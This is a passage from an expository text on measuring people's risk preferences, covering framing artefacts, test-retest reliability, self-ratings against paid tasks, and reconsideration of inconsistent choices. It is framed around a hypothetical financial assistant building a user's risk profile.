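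Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that the estimates came from different gambles in each group. When they used only the gambles every group had seen, the differences in λ disappeared. Walasek, Stewart and Timothy Mullett agreed, but replied that the groups still accepted those shared gambles at very different rates. They also found that λ was an unreliable measure in this kind of experiment. The dispute weakens the claim that loss aversion itself reverses. An assistant still faces a practical problem, because the same user may accept or refuse a bet depending on which other bets came before it.

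A default can have a similar influence because many people leave it as it is. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically in the late 1990s. Many kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a money market fund that was about the safest choice available. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination. An assistant that looked only at these accounts might conclude that the new employees were very risk averse, when many had not changed anything. A slider that starts at "moderate" could create the same problem on a smaller scale.

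### Choosing, pricing, buying and selling

The Las Vegas gamblers who chose a safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot were responding to two different question formats. Choosing between bets invites people to compare the chances of winning, while pricing them in dollars may draw attention to the prizes. Crosetto and Filippin's 2013 article describes a later experiment by William Harbaugh and colleagues, in which people priced six gambles and also chose between each gamble and its average value. Almost half switched between risk aversion and risk seeking when the method changed.

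Even two choice lists can give different measures of the same person's risk preferences, depending on what changes from row to row. The 2013 article also describes a study by David Bruner in which people compared a sure amount with a gamble that improved down the list. One list raised the chance of winning, and the other raised the prize. Up to 58 percent of the participants revealed different risk preferences on the two lists.

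People also tend to ask more for a gamble they own than they would pay to get it. Suppose a user would pay at most $110 for an even chance of $300, but wouldn't sell the same chance for less than $170. The buying price implies a ρ of 0.31 and the selling price a ρ of −0.22, so the user seems cautious as a buyer and risk seeking as a seller. Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata found such a difference in experiments published in 1992. Holt and Laury used choices instead of prices to avoid it.

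An assistant can easily run into this problem when reviewing a portfolio. "What price would persuade you to sell this fund?" treats the user as an owner, and "How much would you put into this fund?" treats them as a buyer. A user who names a high selling price may like the fund's risk, or may just be reluctant to part with something they own. The assistant could instead ask whether the user would rather have the fund or a stated amount of cash, and phrase the question the same way whether or not they own the fund.

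### Hypothetical and real money

An assistant will usually have to ask hypothetical questions, because it can't hand each new user real gambles worth thousands of dollars. Tversky and Kahneman thought this made little difference in tasks like theirs. Holt and Laury tested whether it does when the stakes grow. Participants filled in the price list for a few dollars, then for much larger hypothetical payoffs, then for the same large payoffs in cash, and finally for a few dollars again. To play for the large cash payoffs, they had to give up their earnings from the first round, and nobody refused. The average numbers of safe choices were:

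| Large payoffs | People | Small, real | Large, hypothetical | Large, real | Small, real again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times larger | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 50 times larger | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times larger | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

Increasing the hypothetical payoffs made almost no difference, but increasing the real ones made people much more cautious. At the highest stakes, option B paid $346.50 or $9, and 6 of the 18 participants chose it only when the higher payoff was certain. Of the 93 people who answered both versions at 20 times the original payoffs, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious.

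The small groups at the highest stakes make those averages imprecise. Glenn Harrison and colleagues also pointed out that people completed the list for small payoffs before they saw the large ones, which could have affected their answers. Holt and Laury (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, accepted that the order could bias the estimates and ran a new experiment to avoid this. Large real payoffs again made people more cautious. The last column of the table also shows that people returned almost to their original answers, which counts against the idea that they simply became more cautious as the session went on.

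A single ρ can't describe this pattern, because multiplying every payoff by the same number should leave the choices unchanged. Holt and Laury therefore fitted a function in which relative risk aversion depends on the payoff x:

relative risk aversion = r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r), with r = 0.269 and a = 0.029.

The formula gives about 0.3 for a payoff of $2 and 1.3 for a payoff of $200. At $10,000 it would give about 18, which is implausibly high for an investor, so the formula is useful only within the range of the experiment. Still, it shows why an assistant should record the size of the stakes along with the answer. A user who sounds relaxed about a hypothetical loss of $2,000 may be much more cautious when the money is real.

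Using small real payoffs doesn't solve the problem, since people answered questions about them much as they answered questions about large hypothetical payoffs. An assistant could instead learn from decisions the user already faces, such as how much of a new deposit to put into a volatile fund, although these decisions also have frames and defaults.

### Finding and reducing the artefacts

Most of the checks below change one feature of a question. The assistant should repeat these checks or randomize the formats across many users to allow for random error.

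| Design choice | Direction of the artefact | Check that exposes it | Change that reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with more rows on one side of risk neutrality | Random answers look cautious or bold, depending on the list | Repeat with a list unbalanced the other way | Balance the rows around risk neutrality |
| Amounts in the middle of a list | Answers drift towards the middle | Move the range up or down | Vary the range and combine the answers |
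| Forced single switch | Confusion looks like a definite attitude | Ask several rows separately, including one with an obviously better option | Allow separate answers and flag contradictions |
| List instead of a single choice | More gambles chosen over sure payments | Ask one of the rows on its own | Use the format closest to the real decision |
| Very safe extra option | Often more caution, though not for everyone | Remove the option and ask again | Show every user the same set of options |
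| Wider range of gains than losses | Loss aversion looks stronger, and the reverse for wider losses | Repeat the same bet among different ones | Use equal ranges |
| Default answer or fund | Answers stay near the default | Randomize the starting position | Require an active choice |
| Price instead of a choice | Long shots look more attractive | Ask for both a price and a choice | Use choices between stated options |
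| Selling price instead of a buying price | Sellers look bolder and buyers more cautious | Ask for both prices | Offer a choice between the asset and cash |
| Large hypothetical stakes | Users look bolder than they would be with real money | Compare with the user's real decisions of similar size | Record the stakes and update after real decisions |
| One score for finances and attitude | Wealth or a long horizon looks like a taste for risk | Score the two groups of questions separately | Store ability and willingness to bear losses separately |

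## How well measures of the same person agree

Researchers estimate the combined effect of question format by giving the same people several elicitation methods and comparing the results. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) compared six methods in 1,507 adults and found that the methods disagreed by every standard the researchers applied.

The same person could look cautious on one task and bold on another. People's rank order also changed, so the most cautious people on one task were not reliably the most cautious on the next. Fitting prospect theory didn't remove these inconsistencies, because its parameters also changed from task to task. The inconsistencies arose partly because participants used different decision strategies in different tasks. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a risk preference while they answer, instead of reporting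 one they already have.

### Four tasks, one student

In Holzmeister and Stefan's experiment with 198 Innsbruck students, the typical ρ was 0.39 on a menu of gambles, 0.60 on a Holt and Laury price list, 0.63 on the bomb task and 0.84 on a certainty-equivalent list. For an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000, the implied risk premium is $33 using the menu's ρ and $72 using the certainty-equivalent list's.

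For each student, Holzmeister and Stefan counted how many of the six pairs of methods gave overlapping ranges of ρ. A student with one fixed attitude who made no mistakes would score 6, and a student who answered at random would score 1.3 on average. The real average was 2.8. The simulated students from the random draws mentioned earlier had similar scores, although each combined answers from four different people. People's choices on any two tasks were still correlated, at between 0.22 and 0.37, but choices on one task poorly predicted choices on another.

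Holzmeister and Stefan argue that it is misleading to call the students inconsistent, because the students were aware of how risky their choices were. Suppose each student has one fixed risk attitude and all four tasks measure it. A student who took different amounts of risk without noticing should have rated all four choices as about equally risky, which isn't what happened. A student who did notice must have deliberately gone against their own preferences, which is hard to believe. So at least one of the two assumptions is probably wrong.

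The argument is a weak defence of the answers themselves, because people can know that a choice is risky without knowing why they made it. A student who picks the last gamble on a menu can see that it is riskier than a sure payment, but may not know that a different list would have led to a safer choice. Students with better number skills or a better grasp of the tasks were no more consistent than the others, which counts against confusion as the main cause. But both lists allowed only one switch, which would have hidden some of the confusion.

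### Self-ratings agree better than tasks

The 1,507 people in Pedroni and colleagues' study also answered questionnaires. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) analysed 39 measures from the participants' day in the laboratory. These were 22 self-ratings, 9 measures from behavioural tasks and 8 reports of how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking or gambling.

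The average correlation was 0.20 between two self-ratings, 0.08 between two tasks, and 0.06 between a self-rating and a task. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages were almost what random ranks would have produced.

They then looked for a general factor like g in intelligence research, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on others. They found one for risk and named it R. It accounted for 61 percent of the variation their model explained, but the model explained only 31 percent of all the variation, so R accounts for about 19 percent of the total. R appeared in self-ratings and reported habits but was almost absent from the tasks.

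Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, against the objection that R measures only self-image because people who think of themselves as daring will say so on every questionnaire. In that research, self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with what other people said about the participants, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. They suggest that people rate themselves by remembering real situations, so self-ratings would draw on much more experience than a few minutes of gambles provide. On this view, the opening user's "I'm cautious" deserves more weight than economists have traditionally given to such remarks.

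### Asking the same question again

Researchers measure retest reliability by asking a group the same question twice and correlating the answers. A correlation of 1 means people keep the same positions relative to each other, and 0 means the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones. If nobody's attitude has changed between the two tests and people aren't repeating an answer they remember, reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest is random error.

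The largest collection of such evidence comes from Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, who combined 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. They used a model that separates random error from real change over time. The table sets their estimates beside the six-month retest of 109 people by Frey and colleagues:

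| Type of measure | Six-month retest correlation (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Average correlation with others of the same type (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a study of three measures of attitudes to uncertainty, cites 0.8 as good retest reliability and 0.5 as acceptable agreement between measures of the same thing. On average, no type of measure in the table reaches either figure. Frey and colleagues' R had a retest correlation of 0.85, but it combines a day's worth of answers.

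Reliability also varied widely by topic. It was 0.91 for reports of smoking but only 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour. Among behavioural tasks, it was 0.33 for those about investing and 0.21 for those about insurance. Measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one.

Retest correlations fall substantially as the time between tests grows. They fall more for self-ratings and reported habits than for tasks, because task correlations are so low to begin with that they have little room to fall. Self-ratings are most stable in middle age. An assistant should therefore treat an old answer as weaker evidence than a new one, and should probably ask a 20-year-old again sooner than a 45-year-old.

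Agreement between different types of measure is very weak. The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17, but between types it was about 0.1 or less. At 0.1, people's self-ratings would explain 1 percent of the variation in their choices between gambles.

### What a rating of 8 is worth

Suppose a user answers 8 on the general risk question, where the population average is 5 and the reliability is 0.5. The best guess at the rating this user would give on average, over many askings, is

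best guess = average + reliability × (answer − average) = 5 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 6.5.

The guess moves towards the average because people near the average are more common. Among those who answer 8, more people usually answer 7 and happened to go high than usually answer 9 and happened to go low. The best guess would be 5.75 at a reliability of 0.25 and 7.55 at 0.85. This is a simple case of Bayesian estimation, which combines an answer with what is already known about people in general.

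The guess is still uncertain. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, there is a 95 percent probability that the user's usual rating lies between about 4.5 and 8.5. Asking again makes the estimate more reliable. Two answers that average 8 have a combined reliability of 0.67, which raises the best guess to 7, and four answers with the same average raise it to 7.4. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they won't be if the user remembers the earlier answer.

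The assistant also needs the average for the specific question the user answered. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, surveyed 4,282 Dutch adults, who at first rated their general willingness to take risks at 5.45 on average and their willingness to take financial risks at 4.29. With a reliability of 0.5, the assistant would adjust an 8 on the general question to 6.7 and an 8 on the financial question to 6.1.

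### How much of the disagreement is random error

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even if both depend on exactly the same attitude:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

With Bagaïni and colleagues' averages for self-ratings and tasks, the square root is √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. A self-rating and a task that measured the same attitude, and differed only through random error, would correlate at only 0.39. Correcting for random error raises the observed correlation from about 0.1 to about 0.26, which is still weak.

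Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a more careful correction. Researchers measure the same thing twice and use each answer to predict the other, so that only what the two answers share affects the result. In their sample of 819 students, the correction raised the correlations between four methods from a range of 0.13 to 0.47 to a range of 0.19 to 0.71. Bokern and colleagues applied the same technique to their Dutch sample:

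| Measures compared | Uncorrected correlations | Corrected correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of price list | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Self-ratings in different domains | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Paid tasks and self-ratings | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

The price lists agree far better than their raw correlations suggest, which weakens the more pessimistic readings of Pedroni's and Holzmeister's results. The gap between tasks and self-ratings mostly remains after correction, and Frey and colleagues also found that it remained after a simpler correction. In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, compared with 11 percent for whether the two measures covered the same domain and 7.5 percent for whether they were of the same type.

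The correction assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated. If some people tend to choose the middle of every list, that habit will affect both answers, and the correction will treat it as part of their attitude. Both lists behind the corrected correlation of 0.88 asked people to choose between pairs of gambles, so some of the correlation may come from the shared format.

### Which answers predict real risk-taking

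An assistant can tolerate disagreement between measures if one of them reliably predicts what people do with their money. Bokern and colleagues linked their participants' answers to official Dutch records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment. The table shows how much the chance of owning investments, or of being self-employed, rose with an increase of one standard deviation in each measure, after correction for random error:

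| Measure | Owns investments (average 30%) | Self-employed (average 35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial self-rating | 11 points | 9 points |
| General self-rating | 5 points | 8 points |
| Career self-rating | 2 points (not significant) | 12 points |
| List of gambles against sure amounts | 2 points (not significant) | 2 points (not significant) |
| List of paired gambles with varying odds | 2 points (not significant) | 2 points (not significant) |

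Every self-rating was significantly related to at least six of the seven kinds of behaviour, which included hand-washing and keeping a distance during the pandemic, while no paid task was related to more than three. Correcting for random error strengthened the existing relationships but rarely revealed new ones. The best self-rating for a given behaviour was usually the one about the same domain, so an assistant that invests should ask about financial risk rather than risk in general.

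Bokern and colleagues doubt that the paid tasks predict behaviour poorly because they are complex, since the results changed little among the 1,114 people who understood them best. But the result for investments changed a lot. In that group, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the list of paired gambles were 10 percentage points more likely to own investments, compared with 13 points for the financial self-rating. The estimates are imprecise and the results for other behaviours improved little, but paid tasks may be more useful for some users than the full sample suggests.

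"Prediction" is also too strong a word here, because the financial records describe 1 January 2020, several months before the survey. Some people may have called themselves willing to take financial risks because they already owned shares. An assistant could create the same loop by buying shares for a user, who then looks at the account and reports being more willing to take risks.

Other studies have found weaker relationships. In *Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior Under Risk* (Charness, Garcia and colleagues, 2020), risk measures predicted other financial decisions in the laboratory but not risk-taking outside it. The 1,122 Dutch participants also answered the general and financial questions, but even these answers were not significantly related to any of six behaviours. Weak relationships would have been harder to detect because the sample was about a quarter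 the size of Bokern and colleagues' and participants reported their own behaviour. Self-ratings seem to be the better predictor overall, but how much better is uncertain.

Self-ratings may have that advantage because they capture more than risk aversion. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) also measured prudence and temperance in 658 German children and adolescents. Prudence is a preference for facing an unavoidable risk when one is better off, such as in a year with a bonus. Temperance is a preference for keeping two independent risks apart rather than facing them together. Prudence was strongly related to health behaviour, including excessive smartphone use, while measured risk aversion was not. Answers to the usual survey question were as closely related to prudence and temperance as to risk aversion, and Schneider and Sutter found that this was why they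 predicted behaviour.

If adults' self-ratings work in the same way, an assistant that converts them into ρ will lose some of their useful information. In the one-number utility function behind ρ, relative prudence always equals ρ + 1, so prudence can't vary separately from risk aversion. Two users who dislike risk equally but differ in prudence would get the same profile, although one might want a much larger emergency fund.

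### Why a stable answer can still depend on the frame

A retest repeats the question along with its frame, so it can't separate a lasting attitude from a lasting reaction to the wording. If a wording adds one point to everyone's answer, people keep their relative positions and the retest correlation doesn't change. A correlation also doesn't show a shift in the average between two occasions, such as the rise in the Dutch participants' average general self-rating from 5.45 to 5.77 between the two waves of the survey.

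Two measures can even rank people in the same order but disagree about whether each person is risk averse or risk seeking. In an example from Holzmeister and Stefan, half of a group collects 60 boxes in the bomb task and picks the third gamble on a menu, while the other half collects 70 boxes and picks the fourth gamble. The two measures correlate perfectly, yet everyone is risk seeking in the bomb task and risk averse on the gamble menu.

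Buying and selling prices provide the clearest evidence that reactions to a frame can last. If everyone's selling price exceeded their buying price by a similar markup, an assistant could subtract the markup and recover the same attitude from either price. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, using surveys in which 4,000 American adults named both prices for the same lottery tickets. The two prices were either uncorrelated or weakly negatively correlated, and correcting for random error didn't change this. An earlier paper by the same team, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, reports that each price was nonetheless relatively stable over time. It also reports a small positive correlation between the two prices, of about 0.15 to 0.2, in published experiments with university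 students.

The same split appears in questions that don't mention buying or selling. In a sample of 1,000 American adults, Chapman and colleagues' *Econographics* (2023) found two largely independent kinds of risk attitude. Selling prices correlated with answers to lists that fix a gamble and vary the sure amount, while buying prices correlated with answers to lists that fix one option and improve the gamble offered against it, possibly because people treat the fixed option as something they already own. An assistant that always used one kind of list could get consistent answers from a user for years and still know little about how that user would answer the other kind.

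This affects how far the assistant should trust the rating of 8. Suppose that lasting attitudes account for a quarter of the variation in answers, lasting individual reactions to the wording for another quarter, and random error for the remaining half. The retest reliability is then 0.5, because each person reacts to the wording in the same way each time, and the assistant estimates the attitude as 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. But only a quarter of the variation reflects the attitude itself, so the best estimate is 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.75.

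The assistant could discover this by asking a group of users an equivalent question in a different frame. If people's reactions to the two frames were unrelated, their answers would correlate at 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the formula should use 0.25. To detect a wording that shifts everyone's answers equally, the assistant would have to assign the two versions at random and compare the average answers.

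## Whether people regard their inconsistent answers as mistakes

An assistant that gets conflicting answers from a user could show the user both and ask whether either is a mistake. In experiments on reconsideration, people see their own conflicting choices and can revise either one or keep both. The assistant can drop an answer the user calls a mistake, but a user who stands by both may have a reason for the difference, and the risk profile should then preserve it.

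Most of these experiments concern axioms, the basic rules that expected utility theory requires choices to follow. Under transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

### Showing people their own conflicts

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about their yearly spending money in retirement. All the choices came from one decision tree. In one version, students imagined choosing at age 35 between a safe plan paying $100,000 a year and a risky plan. Under the risky plan, a coin flip decided which choice they would face at 50. After a good result they chose between $150,000 and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. After a bad result they chose between $72,000 and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

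The students saw this tree in seven formats, such as one decision on its own or two complete plans side by side. Expected utility theory requires the same choices in all of them. Yet 25 percent of students chose the safer of two plans when both were shown as a series of coin flips, and 43 percent chose it when both were shown as lists of final payoffs.

A computer then showed students their mismatched pairs of choices and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change one choice, both or neither. They also saw placebo pairs, in which their choices already matched.

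Two to four weeks later, 237 students repeated the procedure. Their inconsistencies fell from 22.4 percent of the possible cases at the start to 8.4 percent at the end of the second session, and their circular preferences fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. The students revised 46.0 percent of the inconsistent pairs they saw and 1.9 percent of the placebo pairs.

The placebo result shows that students didn't change their answers merely because someone asked about them. It can't rule out pressure to be consistent, since the answers in the placebo pairs already matched. Comparing the two sessions, held weeks apart, gives better evidence. Students who revised their answers only to make them consistent would have no reason to choose the same ones both times, but agreement between the sessions rose from 68.1 percent before reconsideration to 72.2 percent after it. The gain was small, and more than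 a quarter of the final answers still differed between sessions.

When students revised a pair of answers, they said in 45.7 percent of cases that they had made a mistake, and in 38.4 percent that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. When they kept a mismatched pair, they said in 56.8 percent of replies that the situations differed enough to justify different answers, and in 24.9 percent that some options were equally good. An assistant that asks users about inconsistent answers should also let them reply that the options are equally good, because a user who doesn't mind either way has neither made a mistake nor revealed two different attitudes to risk.

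Reconsidering made the students' answers less noisy but not clearly more or less cautious. In a model that gave each student a single ρ, the variance of the random error fell by about 70 percent, while average risk aversion didn't change systematically. Benjamin and colleagues found no question format, even among the simpler ones, in which the first answers matched the reconsidered ones, so none of the formats they tested could have replaced the follow-up.

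One inconsistency didn't decline, occurring in 13.9 percent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Some students chose differently at 50 when their plan included turning down the safe $100,000 than when they had never been offered it. After giving up the safe plan, about as many became more cautious as became bolder. One possible explanation is that the $100,000 became a reference point, so that $72,000 felt like a loss, but a model of this kind predicted that students would take more risk.

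None of the seven formats swapped gain words for loss words, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to seeing both versions of the disease problem. Benjamin and colleagues describe older studies that come closer to testing this. In 1991, Paul Miller and N. S. Fagley found that the gap between "lives saved" and "lives lost" disappeared when people wrote down reasons before choosing. In three experiments published in 1997, Winston Sieck and Frank Yates found that writing down reasons reduced framing effects but didn't eliminate them.

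### Choosing a rule before choosing gambles

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), participants saw the rules before they made their choices. Each rule, if accepted, would make a choice on the participant's behalf. Someone who accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. An assistant does something similar when it asks a user to approve a general policy and then trades under it.

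The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, accepted six standard axioms about 85 percent of the time. They accepted deliberately perverse opposites, such as a rule that would pick C over A, only about 10 percent of the time. But accepting an axiom didn't help people follow it. They broke accepted axioms 30 percent of the time and declined ones 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

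Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people 468 conflicts between an axiom they had accepted and gambles they had chosen. In 47 percent of conflicts people changed the gambles, in 13 percent they dropped the axiom, and in 37 percent they left the conflict in place. The results varied widely by axiom:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the gambles | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
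| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an unchosen option doesn't matter | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: changing an outcome both gambles share doesn't matter | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble doesn't matter | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
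| Dominance: take the gamble with better odds of reaching any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Dominance was the most popular axiom, yet people corrected its violations least often. It is more likely that they didn't see how the rule applied, or had grown tired, than that so many knowingly wanted the worse gamble. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last. So if a user dismisses a message about two conflicting answers, an assistant can't assume the user stands by both.

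People who change their gambles aren't always correcting a mistake either. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test online with 500 people, this time focusing on independence and its perverse opposite. People who had accepted independence changed their gambles in 31 percent of conflicts, and people who had accepted the opposite rule did so equally often. Some of them were apparently fitting their choices to whichever rule they had accepted. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were also about twice as likely to change their gambles as to drop independence, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people changed their gambles because they understood independence, one might expect the more reflective group to favour it more.

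### Why other experiments point the other way

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, modified this design and came close to the opposite conclusion. They tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn, giving 948 person-axiom pairs. In 59 percent of these pairs the person never broke the axiom, and in another 16 percent the behaviour was hard to interpret. The remaining 25 percent were clear violations. About 70 percent of those were intentional: the person still broke the axiom after a chance to revise and didn't want it as a rule. In the other 30 percent, the person ended up accepting the axiom and changed their choices between gambles to fit it.

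Some of the gap comes from how the researchers presented the axioms. Herweg and colleagues left out the perverse rules, whose inclusion may have made the standard ones look good by comparison, and they called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a "rule". Participants also reviewed all their choices relevant to an axiom together, including the consistent ones, so they could see a repeated violation as a pattern in their own behaviour. They accepted the four axioms only 61 percent of the time.

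The larger difference is whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues included people who had declined the axiom from the start, and they recalculated their results without them:

| Axiom | Accepted at first (Nielsen and Rehbeck) | Accepted at first (Herweg and colleagues) | Intentional share of clear violations, everyone | Intentional share, only people who accepted at first |
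|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 85% | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Whether the count includes people who declined an axiom affects how many violations appear intentional. Leaving them out removes the people most likely to violate it intentionally. If they are included, anyone who declined the axiom, broke it and changed nothing is labelled an intentional violator by default. In about 70 percent of the cases labelled intentional, the person's view of the axiom was the same at the end as at the beginning.

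Results from a further group of 112 people suggest that the label "intentional" is too generous. Herweg and colleagues' version of consistency concerns gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities but a different layout. For this group, they used a plainer layout that made the two questions identical. Even so, 27 percent of people gave different answers to at least one repeated question, and 71 percent of the clear violations counted as intentional. No obvious principle would lead someone to choose differently between the same two gambles. These people may have been nearly indifferent, or have liked some variety, and seen no need to make their answers match.

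Herweg and colleagues also cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who repeated a 1974 test that Slovic and Tversky had run on only 29 people. Humphrey and Kruse gave 147 people a pair of problems like Allais's. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument for following it, and the rest read an argument for breaking it. The share who broke it was about 41 percent both before and after reading the arguments.

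Many people switched, although the number breaking the axiom barely changed, from 60 to 61. Of the 60 who began by breaking it, 32 switched to following it, a higher rate than Nielsen and Rehbeck found for independence. Of the 87 who began by following it, 33 switched to breaking it. An experiment that gives people reasons only for consistency would detect only the switches to following the axiom.

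Pressure to please the experimenter could affect all these results. Explaining an axiom's appeal to people also shows them which answer the researcher seems to favour. Benjamin and colleagues avoided stating any axiom, and students said they had chosen what the experimenters wanted in fewer than 3 percent of their explanations. But people may not notice or admit such a motive. The screen also told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues later recommended "and", because "but" suggests an error.

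Users probably feel more pressure from an assistant than from a stranger in a laboratory, because they rely on its advice. The assistant could say to the user whose account has fallen to $9,000: "You took the $200 bet in one question and turned it down in the other. In both, a win leaves you with $10,000 and a loss with $8,800. Do you want to give the same answer to both, or do they feel different to you?" It should make keeping both answers as easy as changing one, and give a reason for each option. If it sometimes asked about consistent answers too, users would not learn to treat a follow-up question as a sign that they got something wrong.

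### A true preference beneath the errors

When Allais put his problem to Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, Savage gave the popular, inconsistent answers. He later changed one of them and wrote, in a passage that Nielsen and Rehbeck quote, "I have corrected an error." On this view, people have a stable attitude to risk, but slips and confusion hide it. Economists call removing such errors preference purification.

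The view that inconsistent answers are mistakes is most convincing where people can see that they have miscalculated. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents chose a pair of gambles that left them $10 worse off whatever happened, but nobody chose it when the gambles were already combined. These respondents would presumably want the extra $10, just as someone who added up a bill wrongly would want to pay the correct amount.

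Benjamin and colleagues assume only that reconsidered choices come closer to what people would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. People need not already have a fully formed preference for this to be true. Many philosophers give such idealised attitudes a special role in explaining what is good for a person. The assumption has not had its most important test, because nobody followed the students to see whether their real investments came to resemble their revised answers.

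If this view is right, the assistant should store the answer the user settles on and discard the other. It should also check again later, because part of the students' correction wore off. Their inconsistency rate rose from 11.0 percent at the end of the first session to 15.1 percent when they returned.

Purification becomes more dangerous when the assistant corrects an answer without asking the user. The assistant can't tell from two conflicting answers alone which one is wrong. The user may have taken the $200 bet because of a passing wish to break even, or turned it down because the question left out something they cared about. An assistant that always removed the bolder answer would be treating its own view of risk as the user's.

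### Preferences that take shape during the questions

In a 2016 article, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, although psychologists have found no such inner agent. In a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is at the front, a customer could know everything relevant about cake and fruit, reason perfectly and have complete self-control, and still prefer cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Logic can't be used to determine which of these preferences is the error.

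The same could be true of the $200 bet. The user may understand that both questions lead to $10,000 or $8,800, and still want the bet more when the assistant mentions the missing $1,000. In that case, the user has made no arithmetic error for the assistant to correct.

Slovic argues that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever the question makes prominent. That would explain why the casino gamblers chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. When Cornell students said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted, Benjamin and colleagues counted this as learning about a preference, but on Slovic's account the students could equally have been constructing one. People can also know how risky their choices are, as Holzmeister and Stefan's students did, without having a settled attitude to risk.

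Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic compared the person asking such questions to an architect rather than an archaeologist. An assistant acting as an architect would help the user build an answer. It could ask for reasons on both sides, describe every outcome of each option, show how a policy of taking such bets would affect the account over a year, and then let the user decide. The profile would record the result as a dated decision that the user can reopen. The two earlier answers would matter mainly as a sign that the user still had something to decide.

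If questions help form people's preferences, a brokerage that earns money from trading could design questions that give its users a taste for trading. The users would sincerely endorse that preference, so asking them to confirm their answers wouldn't expose the problem.

Sugden proposes protecting people's opportunities to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent. For the user with conflicting answers, an assistant would leave the $200 bet available but not place it for them. This works while the user is there to choose, but it gives little guidance to an agent that has to decide overnight without them, because any policy it follows will favour one of the user's answers.

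### Rankings that hold in every frame

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a framework that avoids the question of what explains people's choices. In it, option x is unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. If the person chooses x in one frame and y in another, the framework does not rank the two options.

Such rankings can't be circular. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, a person offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because each would be worse than one of the others. But people do choose something. An assistant can therefore always find at least one option that no other option beats, even for a very inconsistent user.

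With prospect theory's 1992 parameters, the equal chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000 was worth 1,374 for sure in the gain version and 1,592 in the loss version. The method therefore ranks a sure 1,700 above the gamble and a sure 1,300 below it, but leaves a sure 1,500 unranked because the two versions disagree. The assistant would store a range for ρ of roughly −1.1 to 1.5 instead of a single number, and would act on the user's behalf only when every value in that range gave the same answer.

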